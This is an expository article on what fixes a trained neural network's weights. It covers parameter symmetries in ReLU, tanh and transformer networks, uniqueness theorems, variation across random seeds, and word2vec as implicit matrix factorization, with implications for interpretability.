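# What determines the learned weights of a neural network, and what that implies for reading them

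## How training sets a network's weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function, set the weights to random values, and then run a procedure called training, which changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a body of data improve by some numerical measure. Chatbots, image classifiers and machine translation systems are all made this way. The result is a file of numbers, with millions for a small research model and hundreds of billions for a large one.

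Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights directly to explain how it produces its outputs. They would like to say, for example, that a certain group of weights copies a name from earlier in a sentence. How much we can learn from such a statement depends on why the weights have those values. Training produced one set of weights, but many other sets would have scored as well, and many would have computed exactly the same function. Anyone who draws conclusions from the weights needs to know which of their features the task required and which have other causes.

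### Neurons and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation:

output = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

A neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1 computes the sum 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. Its output depends on the activation function. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so with it the neuron outputs 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every number into the range between −1 and 1, and here it gives about −0.76. One can treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra unit whose output is always 1 (Shalizi 2023, *Symmetries of Neural Networks*), so the word "weights" usually covers both.

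A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. If each neuron's weights form one row of a matrix W, and the biases form a vector b, the layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the input and σ is the activation function, and a deep network feeds the result into the next layer (Shen, 2023, *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*). Without the activation function, two layers in a row multiply x by one matrix and then by another, which is the same as multiplying once by the product of the two. Networks without activation functions, called linear networks, can do no more than a single matrix can, but theorists like them because the mathematics is tractable.

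### Attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, which combine ordinary layers with components called attention heads. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every later layer computes something from these vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, where writing means adding.

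The job of an attention head is to move information from one token's vector to another's. It does so with four weight matrices:

1. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K each multiply every token's vector, so that each token gets a query and a key.
2. The head multiplies the query of token i with the key of token j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how much token i should take from token j. A function called softmax then turns the scores for token i into positive fractions p_ij that add up to 1. In a model that predicts the next word, only token i itself and the tokens before it compete.
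3. The value matrix W_V turns each token's vector x_j into a value v_j = W_V x_j, and the head mixes the values in the proportions just found: r_i = Σ_j p_ij v_j.
4. The output matrix W_O maps r_i back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's work has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. After the attention heads, a block of ordinary neurons (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) also reads from the residual stream and writes to it. At the end of the network, a final matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

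The larger of the two models in *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), for example, has 1.3 billion weights in 20 layers, with 32 heads per layer. Its residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide and each head uses vectors of 64 numbers, so a single head's query matrix holds about 131,000 weights.

### The loss and the gradient step

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, or training objective. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the loss using two functions. The first is the network, which turns an input into an output, and the second measures how far that output is from the target. For a language model, the second function is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of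 4.6. The weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, however different their weights are.

To lower the loss, the computer works out its gradient, written ∇L: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. A book-keeping method called backpropagation delivers all these rates in one pass. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step against its own rate:

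θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so in practice training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step's gradient on a random sample of the data, called a batch.

Large language models mostly train with a refinement called AdamW. It keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares (Kim 2026, *Same Function, Different Trajectory*). A weight whose gradients are consistently a hundred times smaller than its neighbour's therefore moves about as far. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step ("weight decay"), and this shrinkage does not depend on the network's outputs.

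### What goes into a training run, and what a seed changes

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients that determine a network's weights: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective, and a learning rule, which comprises the update formula, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate. They add that one can record every weight and gradient at every step, but that training is hard to understand because the ingredients interact in complex ways.

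The Pythia models, a family of open language models built for research, are one example of how networks are trained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents about 300 billion tokens long. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences, or roughly two million tokens. The learning rate rose at first and then fell along a cosine curve. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* gives a typical recipe for the initial weights, drawing each one independently at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.

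A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" draws. Changing it changes the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive. The architecture, objective, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and collection of documents stay the same. The Pythia code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so there a new seed also changes which texts share a sequence. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, add two other random draws that some training recipes include: random alterations of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They also describe a source of variation that no seed controls. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which produces tiny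 differences in rounding. Programmers can switch this behaviour off, but doing so reduces speed by around 15% with the software library that Summers and Dinneen used.

*PolyPythias* tested how much these draws matter by comparing ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

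It is harder to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation in final loss over five runs of a 300-million-weight language model: 0.0082 with both varied, 0.0076 with only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 with only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly found that varying any one random factor was enough to produce the full variation between runs of image classifiers. Any small change early in training seems to lead to different final weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) describes an architecture and a training procedure as together defining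 a probability distribution over weights, from which each seed yields one sample.

### Equivalence classes

To compare samples, we need a way to say that two lists of weights are the same in some respect and different in others. Mathematicians use equivalence relations for this. For example, suppose two handfuls of coins are equivalent if they are worth the same amount. Every handful is equivalent to itself. If the first is equivalent to the second, the second is equivalent to the first. If the first is equivalent to the second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. Any relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, and it sorts everything into groups that do not overlap, called equivalence classes. One class holds all the handfuls worth exactly a pound, such as a single pound coin, two 50p coins or ten 10p coins. A shopkeeper who is owed a pound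 has no reason to prefer one of these handfuls, and someone who knows only that the customer paid a pound cannot work out how many 10p coins they used.

"Worth the same to within a penny" lacks the third property, transitivity, because a chain of one-penny differences can lead from one pound to two. It is therefore not an equivalence relation. For the same reason, "behaves almost the same" does not sort networks into separate classes.

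Shen calls two networks functionally equivalent when they produce the same output for every possible input. This exact agreement sorts weight settings into equivalence classes, each containing all the settings that compute the same function. Shalizi concludes that someone who observes only a network's behaviour can at most identify its class, because all the members of a class behave identically.

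### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all this has one input, one hidden neuron with no activation, and one output. The first weight, a, multiplies the input, and the second, b, multiplies the result, so that f(x) = abx. Let the task be to return the input unchanged. With the single training example x = 1, the loss is half the squared error:

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² / 2

*On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses the same network as its opening example. The loss is zero whenever ab = 1. These pairs form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all lie on it and give the same function, f(x) = x. Other functions have their own curves. With ab = 0.5 the network halves its input, and with ab = 1.5 it multiplies its input by 1.5.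 Those two curves are different equivalence classes even though the loss is 0.125 on both, so two networks with equal loss can compute different functions.

The gradient has two entries, (ab − 1)b for the first weight and (ab − 1)a for the second. Suppose training starts at (2, 0.1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The product is 0.2, so the error is −0.8 and the gradient entries are −0.08 and −1.6. One step moves the weights to (2.008, 0.26), and the loss falls from 0.32 to about 0.11. With further steps, the weights converge near (2.05, 0.49). A run that starts at (0.1, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.05), which is the same function with the two weights exchanged. A run that starts at (0, 0) stays there because both gradient entries are zero. This is a saddle point, where the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Random initial weights keep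 a run from starting exactly at such a point.

The loss determines only the product of the two trained weights, which is 1. A whole curve of pairs has that product and the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which pair a run reaches. In this case the starting weights made the difference between stopping at (2.05, 0.49) and stopping at (1, 1). In a network with a billion weights, it is far from obvious how much the loss leaves open, or whether outputs that are right on the training data must also be right elsewhere.

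The value of a alone does not determine what function the network computes. If a = 10, the network could compute any function of the form f(x) = cx, depending on b, and if b is 0.1 it returns its input unchanged. But the value of a does affect how the network responds to further training. Kim considers a network of this same form trained on new data with a target output of 0. After one step of Adam (AdamW without the weight decay) at a learning rate of 0.01, a network that started at (1, 1) multiplies its input by 0.98, while one that started at (10, 0.1) multiplies it by 0.90, even though both computed the same function before the step.

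Products of this sort occur throughout real networks. For instance, the scores in an attention head depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no output. Shalizi suspects that such freedom undermines a common way of reading networks. A researcher finds a unit that responds to one particular face and says that the unit represents that face, but an exactly equivalent network might contain no such unit. Whether Shalizi is right depends on which changes to the weights leave a network's function unchanged.

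## When different weights compute the same function

A parameter symmetry is a rule for changing a network's weights that preserves its outputs for every weight setting of the architecture, such as renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer. Other changes preserve the function only at particular settings, for example where a neuron never switches on. Both kinds of change turn a trained network into other members of its equivalence class, so Shalizi's doubt about reading single units depends on how many such changes there are.

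Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on which inputs we compare them on. The definition given earlier requires agreement on every possible input, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) requires it only on a chosen set of inputs, called the domain. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives the one-neuron example ReLU(x + a) − a. For any positive a, this network returns x when x is at least 1, but it returns −a when x is below −a. Networks with different positive values of a are therefore equivalent on the domain x ≥ 1 but not on the whole number line. Most of the mathematics takes the domain to be all possible inputs.

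### Renumbering, flipping and rescaling neurons

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output. Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ. With an output bias c, the network computes

f(x) = c + v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where wᵢ·x is the neuron's weighted sum of its inputs.

Each neuron contributes one term to the sum, and the order of the terms makes no difference. If neurons 1 and 2 swap places, along with all their weights, the list of weights changes but the function stays the same. This is true for any activation function. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × n).

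With tanh, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The neuron's term becomes −v·tanh(−w·x − b), which equals v·tanh(w·x + b). Each of the n neurons can have either sign, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and together with renumbering they give n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings. For ten neurons that is about 3.7 billion. For 128 neurons, Deng and colleagues put the number of orders alone at about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, and the sign flips raise the total to about 10²⁵⁴.

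ReLU has a scaling symmetry instead of this sign symmetry, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive number λ. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weight by λ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 4 computes the same function as one with incoming weight 6, bias −2 and outgoing weight 2. Since λ can be any positive number, the equivalent settings form a continuous curve, like the hyperbola ab = 1 in the two-weight network. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently, so each adds one dimension to the set of equivalent weights.

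Deng and colleagues calculate what share of the weights' dimensions rescaling accounts for in networks of different shapes. A network with one input, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and one output has 385 weights, and rescaling accounts for 128 of their dimensions, or about a third. In a deep network where every layer has W neurons, the share is only about 1/(W + 1), because each neuron has many more weights but only one scale. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, a single scale covers all the positions.

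Many transformers use smooth activation functions that are neither odd, like tanh, nor scalable, like ReLU. Their neurons can be renumbered without changing the function the network computes, but their weights can't be sign-flipped or rescaled. Most of the freedom to change a transformer's weights while computing the same function is in its attention heads and residual stream.

### Attention heads

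In matrix form, the score that an attention head gives token j for token i is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where the raised T stands for the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Now take any invertible square matrix M of the head's size. Replace W_Q with M W_Q, and W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Mᵀ. The new score is

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K xⱼ

and the two matrices in the middle cancel. The softmax function receives the same scores as before, so the head draws on the same tokens in the same proportions.

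The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way. For any invertible matrix N, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. The head combines the vectors N W_V xⱼ using the same attention weights as before, and N⁻¹ cancels N before the result reaches the residual stream.

With a head size of 128, M has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, and almost any choice of entries gives an invertible matrix. The query-key pair and the value-output pair in a head therefore have 16,384 free dimensions each. The 1.3-billion-weight model described earlier has 20 layers of 32 heads, each of size 64. In a model of that shape, the value-output pairs alone would have about 2.6 million free dimensions, equal to roughly 0.2% of the number of weights, if no heads share their matrices. Swapping heads within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer adds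 their outputs together.

Rotary position encoding, which many language models use to represent word order, removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. It divides the 128 numbers in a query or key into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. If Rᵢ is the matrix that performs these rotations at position i, the score becomes

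xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ Rᵢᵀ Rⱼ W_K xⱼ

The rotations now sit between Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ, so these two matrices cancel only if M commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order in which M and a rotation are applied doesn't change the result. Such a matrix can rotate each pair of coordinates and scale it uniformly, but it cannot mix pairs that rotate at different speeds. That leaves one angle and one scale factor for each of the 64 pairs, so the 16,384 free dimensions shrink to 128. The values keep all their free dimensions because the encoding does not act on them.

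### Rotations of the residual stream

Reading from the residual stream and adding to it do not depend on the coordinates in which the stream represents a token. Suppose we multiply the initial token vectors, and the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, by a rotation U, so that UᵀU is the identity matrix. The stream then holds Ux where it used to hold x. If we also replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with W Uᵀ, each one computes W Uᵀ U x = W x, as before, so the queries, keys, values, neuron inputs and final probabilities all stay the same.

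The rotation has to be the same at every layer because each layer adds its output to the outputs of earlier layers. Deng and colleagues describe a similar constraint in image networks with skip connections, where a block adds its input to its output. The neurons inside a block can be reordered or rescaled independently of other blocks, but any reordering or rescaling of the channels on the skip path must be the same at both ends.

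Without normalisation layers, U could be any invertible matrix, as long as the reading matrices used its inverse. For a stream 2,048 numbers wide, this would give 2,048² free dimensions, or about 4.2 million. But transformers normalise the stream before most layers read it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change this quantity, but a matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes it by an amount that depends on the input. Restricting U to rotations and reflections leaves 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 free dimensions, or about 2.1 million.

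An older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries. It allows only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, which removes another 2,047 dimensions. Both methods usually also multiply each entry by a learned number, which would stop a rotation from preserving the function. To avoid this, one can first multiply these numbers into the matrices applied to the result and then set them to 1.

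### Uniqueness in tanh networks

For some networks, these symmetries, renumbering and sign flips, are the only way that different weights can compute the same function. Sussmann (1992) proved this for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons, provided that both networks being compared are minimal. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function.

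A tanh network of this kind is reducible, meaning not minimal, in three situations. A neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. A neuron's incoming weights may all be zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias could supply instead. Two neurons may have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exact negatives of each other, so a single neuron could replace them.

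To see why nothing else can go wrong, take a network with one input and let that input be a complex number. The function tanh(z) grows without limit as z approaches iπ/2 or −iπ/2, where i is the square root of −1. Points like these are called poles. A neuron tanh(wx + b) with positive w has its nearest poles at

x = −b/w ± iπ/(2w)

so the position of a pole reveals both w and b. Suppose that two minimal networks compute the same function. Flip signs until every w is positive, and subtract one network from the other. The result is a sum of tanh terms that equals a constant everywhere.

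A neuron with the largest w has its first pole closer to the real number line than any pole of a neuron with a smaller w. Neurons with the same w but a different b have their poles elsewhere, so only a neuron with the same w and b could cancel this pole. A minimal network can't contain such a duplicate, so the other network must contain it, with the same outgoing weight. We can then remove the matching pair and repeat the argument with the next largest w until every neuron in one network has a partner in the other. With several inputs, the same argument works along a line through the input space on which different neurons remain different.

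Fefferman (1994) used complex analysis to extend the result to deep tanh networks. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues summarise it, if two such networks satisfy a few generic conditions and compute the same function, they have the same architecture, and their weights differ only by renumbering and sign flips. A condition is generic if the settings that violate it, such as those where two weights are exactly equal, take up no volume in weight space (have measure zero).

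### Uniqueness in ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network has creases rather than poles. It is made of flat pieces, and its slope changes at the creases, where some neuron switches on or off. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along the straight line w·x + b = 0. The position of this line determines w and b up to a common factor, which is the rescaling freedom, but does not determine on which side the neuron is active. Second-layer creases bend where they cross first-layer creases, because the input to a second-layer neuron changes slope there.

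The unknown side can matter even in tiny networks. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, give this example:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

Each side describes a network with two hidden neurons, whose creases are at 0 and 1. But when x is between 0 and 1, both neurons are off in the left network and on in the right one, so no combination of renumbering and rescaling turns one network into the other. The two sides are equal because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so reversing a neuron adds a linear term. Here the two linear terms cancel except for a constant, which the output bias absorbs.

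Stock and Gribonval proved that the weights of a network with one hidden layer can be identified from its function on some bounded domain, up to renumbering and rescaling, if and only if the network meets two conditions. First, no two hidden neurons may be twins, meaning that the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. Second, the products of outgoing and incoming weights must not add up to zero in any group of hidden neurons. (In the example above they do, since −1 + 1 = 0.)

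Restricting inputs to a bounded domain can allow different weights to compute the same function. The absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which uses two twins. Stock and Gribonval show that the function's values on the whole number line determine these weights, but its values on any bounded set of inputs do not. For instance, 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 also equals the absolute value for every x up to 1, but not for larger x.

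Deeper networks need more conditions. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that each has some weight settings that no other generic setting can imitate, apart from renumbered and rescaled copies. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions that one can check for a particular network and domain:

1. In each hidden layer, no neuron's list of incoming weights is a weighted sum of the others' lists. This again requires layers that never get wider.
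2. Every neuron switches between on and off somewhere inside the range of values that its layer receives.
3. Wherever a neuron switches, the later layers pass the change on, so that it leaves a crease in the network's output.
4. The creases from later layers never join up into a complete straight line (or a complete hyperplane, if there are more than two inputs), since this would look like a crease from an earlier layer.

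If two networks of the same shape both satisfy these conditions and agree on the domain, their weights differ only by renumbering and rescaling. The proof identifies the first layer from its straight creases, removes it, and treats the rest as a network with one fewer layer. An earlier method by Rolnick and Kording (2020) allows layers to widen, but it requires every neuron's crease to cross those of all neurons in the neighbouring layers. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider that a strong assumption and give an example of a network with two neurons in each hidden layer that satisfies their conditions but not Rolnick and Kording's.

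Later work shows that nearly every architecture has some identifiable weight settings. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves this for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) requires only that the input and every hidden layer be at least two wide. In both cases the identifiable settings fill a region with positive volume. Within that region, rescaling is the only way to vary the weights continuously without changing the function, so the set of functions the architecture can compute has as many dimensions as there are weights, minus one for each hidden neuron. Neither theorem implies that a trained network lies in that region.

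Researchers have only begun to classify the symmetries of transformers in this way, according to Grillo and Montúfar. The changes to attention heads and the residual stream described above all preserve the function, but other changes may preserve it too.

### Duplicates, dead neurons and hidden symmetries

The simplest case involves two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias. They always produce the same value, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the result. Outgoing weights of 3 and 1 give the same result as 2 and 2, or 104 and −100. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values without changing the function.

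In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, uniqueness can also fail without any exact coincidence among the weights. Grigsby and colleagues call the extra freedoms hidden symmetries. A simple case occurs with one neuron per layer, as in the network

ReLU(ReLU(x + a) + c)

When c is negative, this equals ReLU(x + a + c), so the output depends only on the sum of the two biases. For example, the pairs (1, −2) and (5, −6) both give ReLU(x − 1). Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use this example to show why their third condition is necessary. The first neuron switches on at x = −a, but the second neuron is off there, so the output has no crease at that point. This happens for every negative c, and so for half of all pairs of biases.

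Other hidden symmetries come from neurons that are never on. A neuron in the second layer receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it stays off for every input. Small changes leave those weights negative and so don't affect the output. If each weight and bias starts out positive or negative with equal probability, a neuron that reads from two others has a one in eight chance of starting in this state. For a neuron that reads from 100 others, the chance is about one in 10³⁰, although other combinations of weights can also keep a neuron off. Grigsby and colleagues point out that two neurons in neighbouring layers may also never be on at the same time, even though each is on for some inputs, in which case the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

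They also estimated how many independent directions of small weight change can alter the function of a randomly initialised network. Their experiments suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as the input and the layers get wider together. Large networks tend to be both deep and wide, so these trends don't show how likely they are to have hidden symmetries.

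Grillo and Montúfar prove that removing every unnecessary neuron does not always make the weights unique, although it does for a single tanh layer. They construct networks in which two neurons of the last hidden layer are on for every input. These neurons act as though they had no activation function, so the network computes the same function if their incoming weights are mixed by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix and their outgoing weights by its inverse. The same algebra applies to queries and keys. The matrix has four free entries, and ordinary rescaling accounts for two of them, which leaves two new free dimensions. Yet no smaller version of the architecture can compute the function, because the two neurons carry two independent pieces of information. Networks like this also fill a region of positive volume in parameter space.

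Checking a network layer by layer does not establish that the whole network is identifiable either. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, construct networks that are not identifiable even though every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own. For one class of networks with two hidden layers, they describe all the settings equivalent to a generic one and give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two settings are equivalent.

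Which of these extra freedoms a network has depends on where it lies in weight space. Deng and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, renumbering and positive rescaling are the only function-preserving rules that apply to all of weight space and satisfy a strong smoothness condition. A hidden symmetry may hold throughout a large region, but no rule that meets this condition extends it to all weights.

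### Why the exceptions may matter after training

In deep ReLU networks, weights with hidden symmetries occupy positive volume, so a random draw can hit one of these exceptions. Exact duplicates and zero weights have measure zero, so a random draw will almost never hit them, but training does not draw weights at random and may still lead to them. For example, the curve ab = 1 has no area, so a randomly chosen point in the plane has no chance of landing on it, yet gradient descent approached it from both of the starting points tried earlier.

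Weight decay can produce an exception during training. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data receives no gradient, so only weight decay changes its weights, shrinking them towards zero, where they would count as reducible. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, which leaves less than 1% of their original size after 50,000 steps. The uniqueness theorems do not establish how often something like this happens in large trained networks, which is a question for experiments.

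A network that is only close to an exception can also have most of the same freedom to change its weights without noticeably changing its outputs. Suppose two tanh neurons have no biases, incoming weights of 1 and 1.001, and outgoing weights of 2 and 3. They are not duplicates, so in an otherwise minimal network Sussmann's theorem applies and the function determines their weights. But changing the outgoing weights to 4 and 1 alters the output by less than 0.001 for every input, which would be hard to detect in outputs measured to two decimal places.

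Networks that compute similar functions need not have similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof of this for networks of any depth, with any activation function in practical use and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. For each such architecture, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs all approach zero while their weights grow without limit, and no choice of equivalent weights prevents the growth. Uniqueness theorems require two functions to agree exactly, which no finite set of measurements can establish.

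These theorems also require the networks to agree on a great many inputs. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues needs a domain with an interior, such as a solid region of the input space. Training uses only a finite set of examples, and as of 2023 the researchers knew of no proof that a finite set of inputs could determine all the weights of a deep ReLU network.

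## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

The uniqueness theorems assume that a network's complete function is known and identify which weights could compute it. Training uses much less information, only a loss calculated from outputs on a limited amount of data. If the loss still determined the weights up to equivalence, any two good networks for the same task would differ only by renumbering, rescaling and similar changes, and a researcher could study one of them and draw conclusions about all the others. Whether the loss does this depends on the architecture, the data and what "equivalent" means.

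### Four kinds of sameness

Two networks can be the same in at least four respects:

1. They compute the same function, so they agree on every possible input.
2. They give the same outputs on the training data.
3. They have the same loss on the training data.
4. They have the same test score, for example the same share of correct answers on questions held back from training.

Each of these is an equivalence relation, because each requires two things to be exactly equal. Networks that compute the same function also match in the other three respects, and networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same loss. No other implications hold among the four relations.

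A network with one input and two ReLU neurons can compute f(x) = ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(−x), where v is a weight. With v = −1 it returns x, and with v = 1 it returns the absolute value of x. If every training example is a positive number, the second neuron always outputs 0 on the training data, so the two networks have the same outputs and the same loss there, even though their outputs differ on every negative input.

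Networks with equal loss can also produce different outputs, as in the two-weight network. Equal test scores constrain outputs even less. Two classifiers that each get 90 out of 100 questions right may make the same ten mistakes, or they may share no mistakes and differ on 20 questions.

### Three premises

The claim that the objective determines the weights up to symmetry needs three premises. Exactly one function must have the lowest loss, training must reach that function, and parameter symmetries must connect all the weight settings that compute it.

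For a language model trained on unlimited text, the first premise is nearly right. Suppose that after some context the next token is y with true probability p(y), and that the model gives it probability q(y). The average loss in that context is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if q = p, so every context that occurs has exactly one best prediction. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* points out that language models that fit the data-generating distribution perfectly would all define the same distribution over text.

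In a finite dataset, nearly every long context occurs only once, so the lowest possible training loss requires a probability of 1 for whichever token came next. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. If there are two possible tokens and the right one's score is higher by 5, the loss is 0.0067. If it is higher by 10, the loss is 0.000045, and larger gaps always reduce it further. No finite weights reach the minimum, so strictly speaking there is no best function. A penalty on large weights can create a minimum, but the objective then depends directly on the weights, not only on the function they compute.

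How much this matters depends on how often training repeats its data. The Pythia models went through their data roughly once, so almost every batch was new and its loss was a fair estimate of the loss on fresh text. Even then, the objective doesn't determine how the model behaves on contexts that never occur in the training data, because they contribute nothing to the loss.

The second premise has to be tested by experiment. It fails in the two-weight network if training starts at (0, 0), and the evidence from larger networks comes below. The last section gave theorems proving the third premise for some networks, such as minimal ones with a single tanh layer, and counterexamples for others, such as deep ReLU networks with hidden symmetries. Whether it holds for transformers is an open question.

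### Word vectors

The claim comes closest to being true for word2vec, a 2013 program that learns vectors for words from the words that occur near them. Each word has one vector, w, for when it is the word under study and another, c, for when it is in another word's context. The best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, goes through the pairs of neighbouring words in a text and raises s(w·c) for each, where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For each real pair, it also draws k random context words and lowers s(w·c) for those. The vectors therefore affect the objective only through the products w·c.

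In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which products are best. Suppose the text contains N pairs in all. The word occurs in n(w) of them, the context in n(c), and the two together in n(w,c). The random draws will produce this same pair about k·n(w)·n(c)/N times. If z stands for w·c, the pair contributes

n(w,c) log s(z) + [k·n(w)·n(c)/N] log s(−z)

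to the quantity that training raises. Its derivative is zero when n(w,c)·s(−z) = [k·n(w)·n(c)/N]·s(z). Because s(z)/s(−z) = eᶻ, this gives

w·c = log [n(w,c)·N / (n(w)·n(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, the logarithm of how many times as often the two words occur together as they would by chance. For example, if a word occurs in 1,000 of a million pairs and a context word in 2,000, they would occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With k = 5, the best product is log 20 − log 5 = log 4, or about 1.4.

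The best products thus form a table computable from word counts, and training adjusts two matrices, W and C, to make their product WCᵀ equal that table. Replacing every w with Aw and every c with A⁻ᵀc, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the products unchanged. An attention head's queries and keys have the same freedom. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K free dimensions for vectors of length K, or 90,000 when K is 300.

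There is no other freedom if the columns of each matrix are linearly independent. Suppose that W′ and C′ give the same table as W and C. The columns of W and of W′ both span the column space of the table, so W′ = WAᵀ for some invertible A. Substituting this into WCᵀ = W′C′ᵀ and cancelling W gives C′ = CA⁻¹, which is the transformation above. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* removes the freedom to choose A by fixing K linearly independent context vectors in advance, since the identity is the only A that leaves them all unchanged.

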